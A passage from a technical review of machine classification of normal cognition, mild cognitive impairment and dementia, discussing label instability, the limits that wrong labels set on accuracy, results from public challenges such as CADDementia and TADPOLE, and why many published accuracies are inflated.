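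Test-score rules are more objective than clinical judgement, but not necessarily more stable. Thomas, Edmonds and colleagues (2019), in *MCI-to-normal reversion using neuropsychological criteria in the Alzheimer’s Disease Neuroimaging Initiative*, applied a similar rule to about 1,200 ADNI participants at entry and again a year later. Of the people with MCI at entry, 15.8% became normal and 17.2% developed dementia. Of the people who were normal at entry, 19.5% moved into MCI, compared with 4.1% under ADNI's own diagnoses. Overall, 73% of people kept the same label under the rule and 88% under ADNI's diagnoses. Part of this difference is artificial, because ADNI's clinicians seem to have carried old diagnoses forward. Still, disease alone can't easily explain why nearly a fifth of the normal group moved into MCI within a year.

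Any fixed rule for diagnosing MCI from test scores must specify how many low scores count as impairment. *A Comparison of Operational Definitions for Mild Cognitive Impairment* cites German data in which 71% of healthy people had at least one low score out of ten, while fewer than 10% had five or more. Requiring only one low score will therefore label many healthy people as impaired, while requiring five will miss people in the early stages of decline. The paper compared four definitions in 558 memory-clinic patients, all of whom had complaints and at least one low score. The definitions classified 35% to 58% of these patients as impaired. Of the patients each definition classified as impaired, 39% to 46% developed dementia within three years, compared with 26% of the whole sample.

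In that study, the definition that allowed for the usual number of low scores predicted dementia best, but this advantage may not hold in other populations. *Comparing the predictive validity of four MCI definitions for incident dementia* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,073 older residents of the Bronx and found that definitions with higher sensitivity had lower specificity. Their Youden indices did not differ significantly at any point from two to seven years. In an Italian community sample, *Conventional and neuropsychological criteria for mild cognitive impairment show similar prognostic value* found little difference between the usual clinical criteria and a test-score rule over 12 years.

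These results weaken the claim that re-scoring reveals the correct labels, because labels much closer to the truth should predict dementia much better in ordinary populations, and the re-scored labels don't. Re-scoring does show that a large share of people would change class under another defensible definition. Clinicians have also noticed this problem, and the Italian specialists who took part in the consensus exercise *Diagnosis and management of subjects with mild cognitive impairment in clinical practice* called for agreed cut-off thresholds.

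### Progression and return to normal

Following people over time avoids some of these arguments about definitions, because dementia eventually becomes obvious. The rate at which people with MCI develop dementia depends on where researchers recruit them. *Making the Best Out of IT*, a paper on exercise games for older adults, collects these rates from earlier studies.

| | Memory clinics | General population |
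|---|---|---|
| Progress to dementia, per year | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Return to normal cognition | 14% | 31% |

Other summaries give similar ranges. *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability* puts reversion at 8–14% in clinics and about 25–30% in the community, though it reports one-year rates from 6% to 53% in single community studies. *Reversible predictors of reversion from mild cognitive impairment to normal cognition* puts annual progression at 10–15% in clinics and 6–10% in population studies. Even the lowest of these progression rates is more than twice the 1–2% for older people in general.

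Memory clinic patients have usually gone to a doctor because something is wrong, and they tend to be more impaired than people tested in the community. Most people tested in the community are healthy, so healthy people who happen to score badly make up a larger part of the MCI group there. The same test and cut-off can therefore produce a fairly reliable label in a memory clinic but a much less reliable one in a screening programme.

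Individual community studies also show that many people with MCI later return to normal. *Factors Predicting Reversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Normal Cognitive Functioning* describes a Sydney study in which 234 people with MCI were reassessed after two years. By then 66 were normal, 157 still had MCI and 11 had dementia. People were less likely to revert if they had problems in several areas of cognition or if a relative had noticed memory trouble. *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors* found that 31.3% of people with MCI in the Japanese town of Hisayama, where more than 92% of older residents took part, were normal five years later. Healio's *Many mild cognitive impairment cases appear to resolve over time* (2021) reports that nearly 50% of newly diagnosed cases returned to normal in a community study led by Columbia University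 researchers.

There are good reasons not to treat these reversion rates as error rates for the label. *Higher risk of progression to dementia in mild cognitive impairment cases* (Roberts, Knopman and colleagues, 2014) found that, among older residents followed in the Mayo Clinic's area, people who had returned to normal still had a raised risk of dementia. *The Clinical Course of Early and Late Mild Cognitive Impairment* suggests that the outlook after recovery depends on how severe the MCI was. People who recovered from late MCI, the more impaired group, were more likely than normal controls to develop late MCI again, while those who recovered from early MCI did no worse than the controls.

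Repeat testing also creates apparent recoveries. People do better on a test they have taken before, and *Practice Effects in Mild Cognitive Impairment Increase Reversion Rates* concludes that this inflates reversion and delays the detection of new impairment. A label based on a single score can also change within months. In a recent German trial, reported in *Computerised cognitive training combined with nutritional counseling in mild cognitive impairment*, everyone had a MoCA score of 24 or less at entry. Six months later, 55% of the 228 people who completed the trial scored above 24. The figure was 62% for those who had started at 22 to 24, and about 35% for those who had started lower.

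All four groups in that trial received some form of brain training and dietary advice, so real improvement may partly explain why people left the MCI range. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many people left it. Regression to the mean and practice with the tests would produce the same pattern, with the most movement among people closest to the cut-off.

The timing of dementia also suggests that the MCI class is a mixture. *Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?* cites a meta-analysis of 66 clinical studies in which 41.5% of people with MCI progressed to dementia. The annual rate was 13.1% in studies that lasted three years, 11.5% in those of up to five years and 7.8% in longer ones. The rate would not fall like this if everyone with MCI had the same steady risk, but it would if some people were already on the way to dementia and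 progressed early, leaving behind a group at lower risk. The studies differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

A diagnosis can also change from dementia back to MCI. *Diagnostic Reversion in Dementia Care* (2025) searched the records of 5,965 patients with dementia in a Californian health system for later diagnoses of MCI. Since most dementia gets worse, this change usually implies that one of the two diagnoses was wrong.

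### Mixed causes and the dispute over biology

Even an accurate MCI label doesn't identify a cause. Chang and colleagues list head injury, the side effects of medicines and low vitamin B12 among the possible causes, some of which are reversible. Memory clinics that try to exclude such patients still end up with a mixture of causes. In the German comparison of definitions, 48 people, about a third of those who developed dementia, had a type other than Alzheimer's.

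ADNI selects for Alzheimer's more strictly, but its MCI class is still biologically mixed. Thomas, Eppig and colleagues report an average spinal-fluid amyloid level of 1,014 picograms per millilitre in 581 people with MCI. Levels below 977 count as abnormal, because amyloid that has built up in the brain no longer reaches the fluid. An average so close to the cut-off implies that very roughly half the MCI class had abnormal amyloid. The same calculation gives a little over a quarter for the normal group, whose average was 1,353. Both estimates assume that the levels follow a bell curve, which is probably only approximately true.

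If those estimates are about right, a finding of abnormal amyloid only about doubles the odds that a person has MCI rather than normal cognition. A model that detected amyloid perfectly from a brain scan would still misclassify a large share of both groups.

Some researchers would blame the clinical label and say that biology should define the disease. The Alzheimer's Association took this position in its 2024 criteria, under which a person with the characteristic brain changes has Alzheimer's disease even without symptoms. The International Working Group, another panel of specialists, requires both brain changes and symptoms for a diagnosis, and generally describes people with only the brain changes as at risk.

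Supporters of a biological definition of Alzheimer's disease argue that the brain changes come first and predict what follows. HealthDay's *MCI, dementia risks up with increasing biological severity of Alzheimer disease* (2025) describes a study by Clifford Jack of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues, which included 5,158 people with normal cognition. The more amyloid their scans showed, the higher their risk of developing MCI or dementia, both over ten years and over a lifetime. Critics object that a raised risk is not an illness. Many people with abnormal markers will die of something else before they have any symptoms, and telling them they have the disease could do harm.

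This dispute has limited bearing on a three-class classifier, because the two sides disagree mainly about what to call people without symptoms. Neither proposes a biological test that separates MCI from normal cognition, and Chang and colleagues point out that no such test exists. Replacing the clinical labels with biological ones would give the classifier a less noisy target, but it would also change which condition the classifier detects. People with a lot of amyloid and good memory would count as cases, while people whose memory is failing because of vascular disease would not.

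### The ceiling set by wrong labels

If the re-scoring by Edmonds and colleagues is right, 34.2% of the people labelled MCI in ADNI are actually normal. A classifier that always identified a person's true condition would call them all normal, and the test would count each one as an error. Its measured recall for MCI would be 100% − 34.2%, or about 66%. In general, if a share f of the labels in a class is wrong, such a classifier has a measured recall of 1 − f for that class.

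By the same calculation, 7.1% of normal labels would be wrong, so recall for the normal class could reach about 93%. If we pool the two samples, 543 of the 825 MCI labels and 483 of the 520 normal labels would be correct. A perfect classifier would then match 76% of the labels when separating MCI from normal cognition. This is only an illustration, because the researchers used different methods to find the two kinds of error.

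The figure of 66% assumes that all 282 people were normal. If we count the 28 who developed dementia as correctly labelled, the ceiling rises to 69%. If only a tenth of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is 90%, and the similar performance of the rival definitions doesn't rule this out. The NACC comparison gives 67% when we treat the test-score rule as the truth, but there the errors fall on both sides of the MCI class.

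A classifier can also exceed the ceiling by predicting the label instead of the person's condition. If its inputs include the story test and the CDR, it can learn ADNI's diagnostic rule and reproduce the MCI label even for people who are actually normal. An MCI recall of 80% in ADNI is therefore possible, but it may reflect how ADNI assigns its labels more than the patients' condition.

Normal people wrongly labelled as having MCI can explain at most part of MEMOIR-VLM's difficulty with the MCI class. Its MCI recall was 55%, well short of 66%. If a third of the class were really normal and the model classified them correctly, at least a third of the class should have been classified as normal, but only about a quarter was. This test isn't clean, because this version of the model received the CDR sum of boxes, which would have helped it reproduce even the wrong labels. But normal people with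 an MCI label can't account for the fifth of the class that the model classified as having dementia. Those errors need another explanation, such as genuine overlap between the classes or disagreement about who is still independent.

### When label errors average out in training

When a classifier is tested, a wrong label always makes a correct answer count as wrong. Wrong labels do less harm in training, provided that the errors are random.

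Take the two classes CN and MCI, and suppose that every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, whatever the person's scores. Among people with a given set of scores, let p be the share who truly have MCI. The share who carry an MCI label is then

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

As long as ρ is below one half, this is more than 50% exactly when p is more than 50%. The most common label at each score is still the correct one, so a classifier with enough data puts the border in the right place. However, the wrong labels multiply the contrast between the classes by 1 − 2ρ. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the contrast is 60% of what it would be with correct labels, and the developer needs more data to find the same border.

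Errors that mostly go one way do not average out. Let a be the chance that a truly normal person has an MCI label and b the chance that a person with true MCI has a normal label. The share of MCI labels now passes 50% when

p = (½ − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the pooled ADNI figures, a is 282 out of 765, or 37%, and b is 37 out of 580, or 6%, which puts the border where p is 23%. A classifier trained on these labels would therefore classify a person as MCI even if the true chance of MCI were only one in four. In the severity model with d = 1.5 and equal numbers of both groups, the border would move by 0.8 standard deviations, and the share of normal people classified as MCI would rise from 23% to 52%. Ten times as much data with the same labelling errors would not correct this shift, only estimate the misplaced border more precisely.

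The calculation assumes that the wrong labels fall at random among normal people, but Tuokko and Gabriel's results suggest that they cluster near the border with MCI, where they would do less damage. If clinicians err equally often in both directions near the border, the classifier still learns to place it correctly, although its test score is lower. The learned border shifts if clinicians err more often in one direction, as the primary care doctors did when they underrated impairment.

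Errors in the MCI label are most troublesome when they depend on something the classifier can detect. Chang and colleagues note that people with poorer schooling and people from ethnic minorities tend to score lower on cognitive tests for reasons unrelated to brain disease. If clinicians diagnose MCI too readily in these groups, a classifier that is given a person's education level, or can infer it from speech, will learn to do the same. Measuring its accuracy will not reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same bias.

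Routine health records are an extreme example of one-sided error. *Detection Rates of Mild Cognitive Impairment in Primary Care* compared the diagnoses recorded by 226,756 US primary care clinicians with the number of cases expected among their older patients. On average, about 19% of patients were expected to have MCI, but only about 1% had the diagnosis, and the average detection rate was around 8%. If the expected figure is right, about 18% of the patients without an MCI diagnosis have the condition. A developer who uses patients without a diagnosis as the normal class will train a classifier to overlook MCI, however many records it learns from.

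## Results of public challenges with hidden diagnoses

Developers who test a classifier on people whose diagnoses they can see may adjust the method, often unintentionally, until it suits those particular people. Public challenges make this much harder because the organisers release the test scans or recordings, withhold the diagnoses and score the entrants' predictions. Every method is also tested on the same people, so no team can score higher by recruiting an easier sample.

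### CADDementia

The best-documented challenge with all three classes is CADDementia, which a group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam launched in March 2014. *Standardized evaluation of algorithms for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (Bron, Smits and colleagues, 2015) describes a test set of 354 MRI scans from hospitals in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Porto. The scans came from 129 cognitively normal people, 122 with MCI and 103 with Alzheimer's dementia. Entrants knew that the classes were about equal in size but not the exact numbers. They received each person's age and sex, along with 30 further scans with diagnoses. They could also train on any other data they had, and most used ADNI.

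Fifteen teams submitted 29 algorithms. The algorithms' accuracy on the hidden test ranged from 32.2%, about the same as guessing, to 63.0%. Nearly all of them had done better on the 30 scans with visible diagnoses. One fell from 90% to 56%, and another from 83% to 39%. A drop was likely because 30 scans give only a rough estimate and some teams had tuned their methods on them. Without the hidden test, the teams could have reported the higher figures in good faith.

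The winning team came from the University of Copenhagen and the company Biomediq. *Differential diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease* (Sørensen, Igel and colleagues, 2017) describes their method. It took 16 measurements from each scan, including the thickness of the cortex and the volume, shape and texture of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. A simple linear classifier then combined the measurements. The classifier produced these results on the hidden test.

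| Reference label | Put in CN | Put in MCI | Put in dementia | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | 125 | 3 | 1 | 96.9% | 0.86 |
| MCI | 64 | 35 | 23 | 28.7% | 0.63 |
| Dementia | 15 | 25 | 63 | 61.2% | 0.88 |

The method correctly classified almost every normal person, but it classified more than half of the people with MCI as normal. Of its 131 errors, 115 (88%) were between adjacent classes. Most of the others were people with dementia classified as normal. MEMOIR-VLM, whose inputs included cognitive scores, almost never made this error.

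The other entries also had difficulty with MCI. Nineteen of the 29 entries included probabilities, so the organisers could calculate an AUC for each class. MCI had the lowest AUC in 18 of those 19, and no entry exceeded the winner's MCI AUC of 0.63. Recall was less consistent because the classifiers' decision boundaries differed. MCI had the lowest recall in 19 of the 29 entries and tied for lowest in another, but it had the highest recall in two.

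The winner led by a small margin and was not significantly more accurate than the next five entries. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy ran from 57.9% to 67.5%. The highest of 29 scores is also likely to overstate a method's accuracy a little, because chance helps determine which entry comes first. The effect was probably slight here, because the same method reached 62.7% when Sørensen and colleagues tested it on data from ADNI and a similar Australian study.

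CADDementia stayed open for another decade and closed to new participants in November 2024. Its *Results of the participating algorithms* lists 48 entries, none of which beat the 2014 winner. Fourteen of them are later entries from outside teams, the best of which reached 56.8%. But few teams seem to have tried to beat the record, and the newest entry dates from November 2017, so the results don't show how methods from the 2020s would perform.

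A second hidden test from the same period gave a similar figure. Bron and colleagues report preliminary results from the Alzheimer's Disease Big Data DREAM challenge, in which entrants trained classifiers on ADNI data, then used MRI, genetic data and years of education to diagnose people from a European study. The best accuracy was 60.2%, though each of the two test sets had only 107 people.

Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether more data would have helped. They trained their classifier on random samples of 50 to 600 people and tested each version on 49 others, repeating the procedure 100 times. Accuracy on the training and test groups converged as the samples grew, which suggests that more data would have added little. Three more flexible classifiers levelled off at about the same accuracy. They concluded that they were close to the best possible result for their 16 measurements.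 That seems right, but a scan contains far more information than those 16 measurements, and a network that uses the whole image could find something they left out.

### Trading one class's recall for another's

The Copenhagen team also submitted a second version of its method, and comparing the two shows more clearly than anything else in the challenge what moving the borders does. Both versions used the same measurements and kind of classifier, but they assumed different shares of people in each class. According to Bron and colleagues, the winning version assumed equal shares. The second assumed that one person in eight was normal, three in eight had MCI and half had dementia, because those shares worked best on the 30 diagnosed scans.

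With these shares, the second version correctly identified 34 fewer normal people, 15 more people with MCI and eight more with dementia. Recall fell from 96.9% to 70.5% for normal people, but rose from 28.7% to 41.0% for MCI and from 61.2% to 68.9% for dementia. Overall accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The overall AUC, which CADDementia calculates by comparing the classes two at a time and averaging, was 0.788 for both versions. The second version was therefore no better at ranking people, even though its MCI recall was 12 points higher. It classified 110 people as MCI, compared with 63 for the first version, and the share of them whose diagnosis was MCI fell from 56% to 45%.

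Other entries show how far this can go.

| Entry | CN recall | MCI recall | Dementia recall | Accuracy | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, winner | 96.9% | 28.7% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 0.788 |
| Copenhagen, second version | 70.5% | 41.0% | 68.9% | 59.9% | 0.788 |
| Abdulkadir and colleagues | 45.7% | 65.6% | 49.5% | 53.7% | 0.777 |
| Organisers, best entry | 68.2% | 39.3% | 68.9% | 58.5% | 0.721 |
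| Severity model, d = 1 | 69% | 38% | 69% | 59% | 0.77 |

The Freiburg team led by Ahmed Abdulkadir submitted the algorithm with the highest MCI recall of the original 29 entries, more than double the winner's. It reached this recall by classifying 199 of the 354 people as MCI, when only 122 had that diagnosis. Its probabilities ranked people almost as well as the winner's, and Bron and colleagues believe that better assumptions about class sizes would have raised its accuracy. The team had trained it mostly on ADNI, where MCI is often the largest class. In the ADNI set that the Copenhagen team used, for example, 234 of the 504 people had MCI. The Freiburg algorithm's boundaries between classes may therefore have suited ADNI better than the hospital data.

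The organisers submitted five entries of their own, outside the official ranking. Two of them had the same AUC for normal people, 0.792, but one identified 47.5% of the people with MCI and the other only 4.9%. A reader who saw only the MCI recall would think that one method had worked and the other had failed.

A change of population can also shift errors from one diagnosis to another. When Sørensen and colleagues tested their method on 649 people from ADNI and the Australian study, recall was 79.0% for normal cognition, 57.8% for MCI and 40.3% for dementia. In the challenge, overall accuracy was almost the same, but MCI recall was half as high. Part of the difference may come from the assumed class sizes. Accounts disagree on whether these were equal; Sørensen and colleagues write that they followed the training data, in which only a fifth of the people had dementia. But the AUC for MCI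 also fell, from 0.683 to 0.631, so the hospitals' MCI patients were harder to pick out. Sørensen and colleagues suspect that many of them were at an early stage, when the brain has shrunk very little. The hospitals' patients were also about ten years younger than ADNI's volunteers, and those with dementia were probably more severely affected.

### One severity score in practice

In all three classes, recall for the organisers' best entry is within about a point of the severity model with d = 1. One close match among 48 entries is weak evidence for the model, particularly when its one adjustable number is free to vary. The model's AUCs with d = 1 are also higher than the entry's, at 0.84 against 0.775 for normal cognition and 0.64 against 0.544 for MCI. The winner's three AUCs are close to the model's, but its recall figures are very different because its borders between classes were in different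 places.

A better test of the model is the entry by Katja Franke and Christian Gaser, which did use a single score. They trained a program on 561 healthy people to estimate age from a brain scan. For each person in the challenge, they calculated the gap between estimated and real age and applied two cut-offs, one for MCI and a higher one for dementia. The only patients used to develop the method were among the 30 scans that set the cut-offs. The entry came sixth, with an accuracy of 56.2%. Recall was 58.9% for normal cognition, 43.4% for MCI and 68.0% for dementia. This single measure of how old a brain looks did nearly as well as methods that combined dozens of measurements from hundreds of patients.

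Because this entry used one score, its confusion matrix also shows roughly how far apart the classes are. The entry classified 76 of the 129 normal people as normal, along with 48 of the 122 people with MCI. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 0.5 standard deviations apart, and the upper cut-off gives almost the same answer. The averages for MCI and dementia are further apart, by 0.9 or 1.4 standard deviations depending on the cut-off used. These two estimates disagree because the scores of people with dementia vary more. On this measure, MCI is much closer to normal ageing than to dementia, which would explain why 64 of the winner's 87 errors on people with MCI put them in the normal class.

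### TADPOLE

In a later challenge, described in *The Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*, Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020) asked teams to forecast diagnoses that nobody had yet made. They gave the teams the past records of ADNI volunteers who were due to return for further visits, and asked them to estimate each person's chance of each diagnosis in every month of the next five years. About a year and a half after the teams submitted their forecasts, 219 of the volunteers had returned, and Marinescu and colleagues compared the forecasts with the new diagnoses.

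The winning team, Frog, reached an overall AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.788 for CADDementia's winner on the same measure. But Frog had each person's earlier diagnoses and cognitive test scores, while CADDementia's entrants had only one scan per person, with age and sex. Some of the test scores Frog used are circular features, because ADNI's clinicians use them to make the diagnosis. The higher AUC therefore doesn't mean that classifiers had got much better at recognising MCI.

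Earlier diagnoses are even more helpful, since most people keep the same one over such a short time. Only 18 of the 219 people had moved to a worse class. Marinescu and colleagues therefore included a benchmark that repeated everyone's last recorded diagnosis. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.792, against 0.849 for Frog. One team entered a decision tree designed by a clinician, which got the same diagnosis scores as the benchmark.

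Frog's advantage over that benchmark looks far larger by AUC, 0.931 against 0.774. But the benchmark repeats each person's last diagnosis, so it gives everyone in a class the same score. It cannot rank a person with mild problems below one in the same class who is close to dementia, and this greatly lowers its AUC. The balanced accuracies are a fairer guide to how much the forecasting added.

TADPOLE's balanced accuracy also differs from the average recall that most studies report under that name. For each class, Marinescu and colleagues average recall with specificity, so guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0.33. Recalculated this way, MEMOIR-VLM's 70.7% becomes 0.778. Frog's 0.849 is still better, but comparing it directly with 70.7% would overstate the difference. The published rankings don't include recall for individual classes, so they don't show how well Frog did on MCI.

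The teams had much more trouble with a second task, forecasting scores on ADAS-Cog13, a standard cognitive test. The best team's forecasts were off by an average of 4.7 points. A basic statistical model that used little more than age was off by 4.2, and only the average of all the teams' forecasts was more accurate than that model. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that practice effects and differences in how staff give the test may explain this difficulty. If so, some changes in diagnosis into and out of MCI are also unpredictable, since clinicians rely on similar tests.

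### Errors in the hidden diagnoses

Entrants cannot fit their methods to hidden diagnoses, but those diagnoses may still be wrong. In CADDementia, a team at each hospital agreed on the diagnosis after neurological and cognitive examinations. The teams followed Petersen's criteria for MCI and applied no fixed cut-offs. Their diagnoses are as open to disagreement as other clinical diagnoses.

Some of the 64 people labelled as having MCI whom the winning method classified as normal may have had early MCI that had not yet changed the brain enough for a scan to detect. Others may have been healthy people who did badly on a test, like the third of ADNI's MCI class who performed normally when Edmonds and colleagues re-scored them. The challenge counts both as errors by the method, although in the second case the error would be in the label.

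A challenge can reveal that a method fits one dataset too closely, but not that the training and test diagnoses share an error. Most entrants trained on ADNI, whose clinicians use criteria similar to the hospitals', so any bias common to both would have gone unnoticed.

The dementia labels have a different weakness, which is that they can name the wrong cause. Bron and colleagues cite studies in which doctors' diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease agreed with autopsy in 70–90% of cases. Marinescu and colleagues cite one in which clinical diagnosis detected 71–87% of confirmed cases but correctly excluded only 44–71% of people without the disease. The people without Alzheimer's were often clearly ill with something else, so such errors probably do more to blur the typical dementia scan than to move people into the MCI class. Bron and colleagues would prefer a reference based on autopsy or, failing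 that, on clinical diagnosis backed by amyloid tests or long follow-up, but few datasets have either.

### Speech

Several recent challenges have used speech, which is cheaper to collect than MRI, but they are much less informative about the three-class problem. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) lists the main speech datasets with their class sizes. In the TAUKADIAL challenge of 2024, 84 people with MCI and 85 healthy people described pictures in English or Chinese. The challenge had no dementia class, so it tested only whether classifiers could tell MCI from normal cognition.

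The PROCESS challenge of 2025 had three classes. Its 197 British participants described a picture, named animals and listed words beginning with P. Only 20 of them had dementia. One entry, *Predicting Cognitive Decline* (2025), mentions 157 people for training and validation, which leaves 40 for the hidden test. If the test had the same mix as the whole, it contained about 15 people with MCI and four with dementia. One correct answer more or less would then change dementia recall by 25 percentage points, so the results can't establish which class is hardest to identify.

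PROCESS-2, the successor dataset, is twice as large, with 200 healthy people, 150 with MCI and 50 with dementia. Its test portion has only 30 people with MCI, so a measured recall of 50% would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The healthy labels are also uncertain, because only 24 of the 200 healthy people have a cognitive test score in the dataset, and their average MMSE score is 27.8, only 1.1 points above the MCI group's 26.7.

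Pahar and colleagues checked whether the groups' speech differs before any classifier is trained. They used existing AI models to convert each recording and each transcript into a list of numbers, then measured how far each person was from the average healthy speaker. The sound recordings did not separate the groups on any of the three tasks. In the transcripts, both the MCI and dementia groups differed reliably from healthy people on animal naming. Only the dementia group did on the picture description, and neither group did when listing words beginning with P. So what people say carries some information about MCI, but how much depends heavily on the task.

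A German study found the same dependence on the task with a general-purpose AI model. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, recorded 208 people at nine memory clinics, of whom 83 were healthy, 59 had MCI and 66 had dementia. They asked Mistral 3.1, an openly available language model, to assign each transcript to one of the three classes, without training it on the task or showing it diagnosed examples. The study was not a public challenge, and the researchers had the diagnoses when they wrote the model's instructions, but the model could not have fitted itself to the labels as a trained classifier can.

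Participants read a short story aloud and described a picture of a mountain scene. After a distraction, they retold the story and described the picture again from memory. Braun and colleagues ran the model with and without this second part.

| Material | First task only | With retelling from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 42.7% | 59.3% |
| Picture | 45.6% | 66.0% |

The figures are average recall across the three classes. Adding the retelling raised them by 17 and 20 points, and Braun and colleagues report that much of the improvement was in recognising MCI. A person with mild memory loss can usually read a page aloud without trouble but may remember little of it 20 minutes later.

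Without the retelling, the model tended to classify people with MCI as normal when it had only their reading of the story, and as having dementia when it had only their description of the picture. Braun and colleagues think this is because describing a picture is more demanding. A trained classifier would learn how well people with MCI usually do on each task and set its thresholds to match. This model was untrained, and its thresholds seem to have been too lenient for the reading and too strict for the picture description.

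The PARLO participants were also easier to tell apart than most clinic patients would be, because the study's entry rules kept out many of the people whom doctors find hardest to classify. The healthy volunteers had no memory complaints and scored no more than 1.2 standard deviations below average for their age on a set of cognitive tests. Everyone in the MCI and dementia groups had an established diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and the study excluded people with depression, major vascular disease or other conditions that could affect their thinking.

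## Why some studies report accuracy above 90 percent

No entry in CADDementia classified more than 63% of people correctly, yet many published studies report accuracies above 90%. In a few of them, MCI has the highest recall of the three classes. If those results held for new patients, the classes would overlap much less than the severity model implies. *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (Yu, Mulholland and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of systems that combine several kinds of data. It found an average accuracy of 92.5% for diagnosis on ADNI data.

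That average comes from only three studies, and the review does not separate two-class from three-class tasks in it. In many of the ADNI studies it covers, the classifiers only had to distinguish Alzheimer's from normal cognition, which is much easier. Yu and colleagues also judged that 40 of the 66 studies had a high risk of bias in participant selection. They estimate that testing within a single dataset typically raises AUC by 5 to 15 points compared with testing on outside data, and they treat the published figures as upper bounds.

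Several papers from 2026 explain particular results better than a general warning like this, because they either change one thing at a time or describe their methods in enough detail to check. They point to circular features, data leakage and small test sets as reasons for high reported accuracy.

### Inputs that clinicians used to make the diagnosis

ADNI's clinicians rely on MMSE and CDR scores to make a diagnosis, so a classifier given those scores can partly reconstruct the diagnosis instead of predicting it.

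Xu and Costen (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers*, measured how much difference this makes. They took 655 ADNI participants (296 normal, 168 with MCI and 191 with dementia) and trained classifiers on three sets of inputs:

- the MMSE, the CDR sum of boxes and the FAQ;
- four blood markers, with age, sex, education and APOE;
- all of these together.

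The blood markers were p-tau217 (a form of tau that rises with Alzheimer's pathology), the ratio of two forms of amyloid, and two proteins linked to nerve damage and inflammation (NfL and GFAP). Xu and Costen repeatedly trained the classifiers on four fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. They chose each classifier's settings using only the training data. The table shows one classifier for each set of inputs.

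| Inputs | Average AUC | Balanced accuracy | MCI recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clinical scales | 0.954 | 84.9% | 71% |
| Blood markers, age, sex, education, APOE | 0.746 | 57.5% | 20% |
| Everything | 0.954 | 85.0% | 73% |

Adding the blood markers to the scales did not measurably improve classification. The best combined classifier reached an AUC of 0.956, but chance could easily explain its small difference from the scales alone. By contrast, adding a single scale to the blood-marker model raised its AUC from 0.746 to 0.842 with the MMSE, 0.890 with the FAQ and 0.950 with the CDR sum of boxes.

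Using only blood markers and background data, the model had an AUC of 0.92 for normal cognition against dementia, 0.76 for MCI against dementia and 0.69 for normal cognition against MCI. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of equal width, the group averages are about 1.9, 1.0 and 0.7 standard deviations apart. The two shorter distances nearly add up to the longest, as we would expect if the classes lie along one scale. The model put 48% of the people with MCI in the normal class and 32% in the dementia class. It classified the other 20% correctly, while picking one of the three classes at random would be right about a third of the time.

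Xu and Costen also tested an outside group of 130 people from the Center for Neurodegeneration and Translational Neuroscience, a US research collection. The data for this group lacked p-tau217 and the amyloid ratio, so they trained a reduced model without them. The best of four classifiers reached an AUC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.635 to 0.764), about the same as in ADNI, and recognised 15 of the 56 people with MCI. Because p-tau217 had supplied most of the full model's information, this result is only weak evidence of how the full model would perform elsewhere.

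Circularity doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.954 and 0.746. Clinicians define MCI and dementia by cognition and daily function, so tests of these should predict the labels better than blood proteins do, even if no clinician had seen the scores. The FAQ isn't among ADNI's entry rules, but it measures the independence that the physician has to judge. To separate the two effects, researchers would need scores from good cognitive tests that the diagnosing clinicians had not seen. A circular feature also doesn't guarantee a high score, since MEMOIR-VLM received the CDR sum of boxes and still had a balanced accuracy of only 70.7%.

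Even though its inputs included part of the answer, the combined classifier in the table did worst on MCI, with a recall of 73%, compared with 88% for normal cognition and 91% for dementia.

Hashmi (2026), in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease Using Explainable Machine Learning on Clinical Biomarkers*, went further and included the overall CDR score itself. The classifier used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and data from 1,641 people at their first ADNI visit. On 247 people held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.982 and an accuracy of 94.3%.

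The average CDR was 0.0 in the normal group, 0.5 in the MCI group and 1.0 in the dementia group, with almost no spread in the first two. ADNI requires a CDR of 0 for entry to the normal group and 0.5 for entry to the MCI group, so a simple CDR cutoff could separate the two almost perfectly. Hashmi's analysis of the inputs confirms that the CDR had by far the most influence on both classes.

Hashmi suggests that scans and genetic data may add little once clinical scores are available, and that the CDR alone may be enough to decide which primary care patients need a specialist. The results don't support either idea. No other input can add much to a score that already gives most of the diagnosis, and a practice that has a patient's CDR score has already done much of the assessment that a screening tool is supposed to guide. Hashmi also describes the test on the 247 people as external validation,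 but they came from ADNI too.

Training a classifier on circular features, meaning those used to make the diagnosis, may also inflate its accuracy. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Nicolae and Mocanu, 2026) used 1,075 ADNI scans from 982 people and kept each person's scans on one side of the split between training and test data. Using the scan alone, the network classified 58.7% of the 63 test scans correctly. Adding four brain volumes, which play no part in the diagnosis, raised accuracy to 73.0%. Adding four cognitive scores instead, including the MMSE and the CDR sum of boxes, raised it to 87.3%. With those scores, the network correctly classified 19 of 21 MCI scans, compared with 19 dementia scans and 17 scans showing normal cognition. Nicolae and Mocanu regard the 87.3% as an upper bound that mostly reflects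 ADNI's labelling rule.

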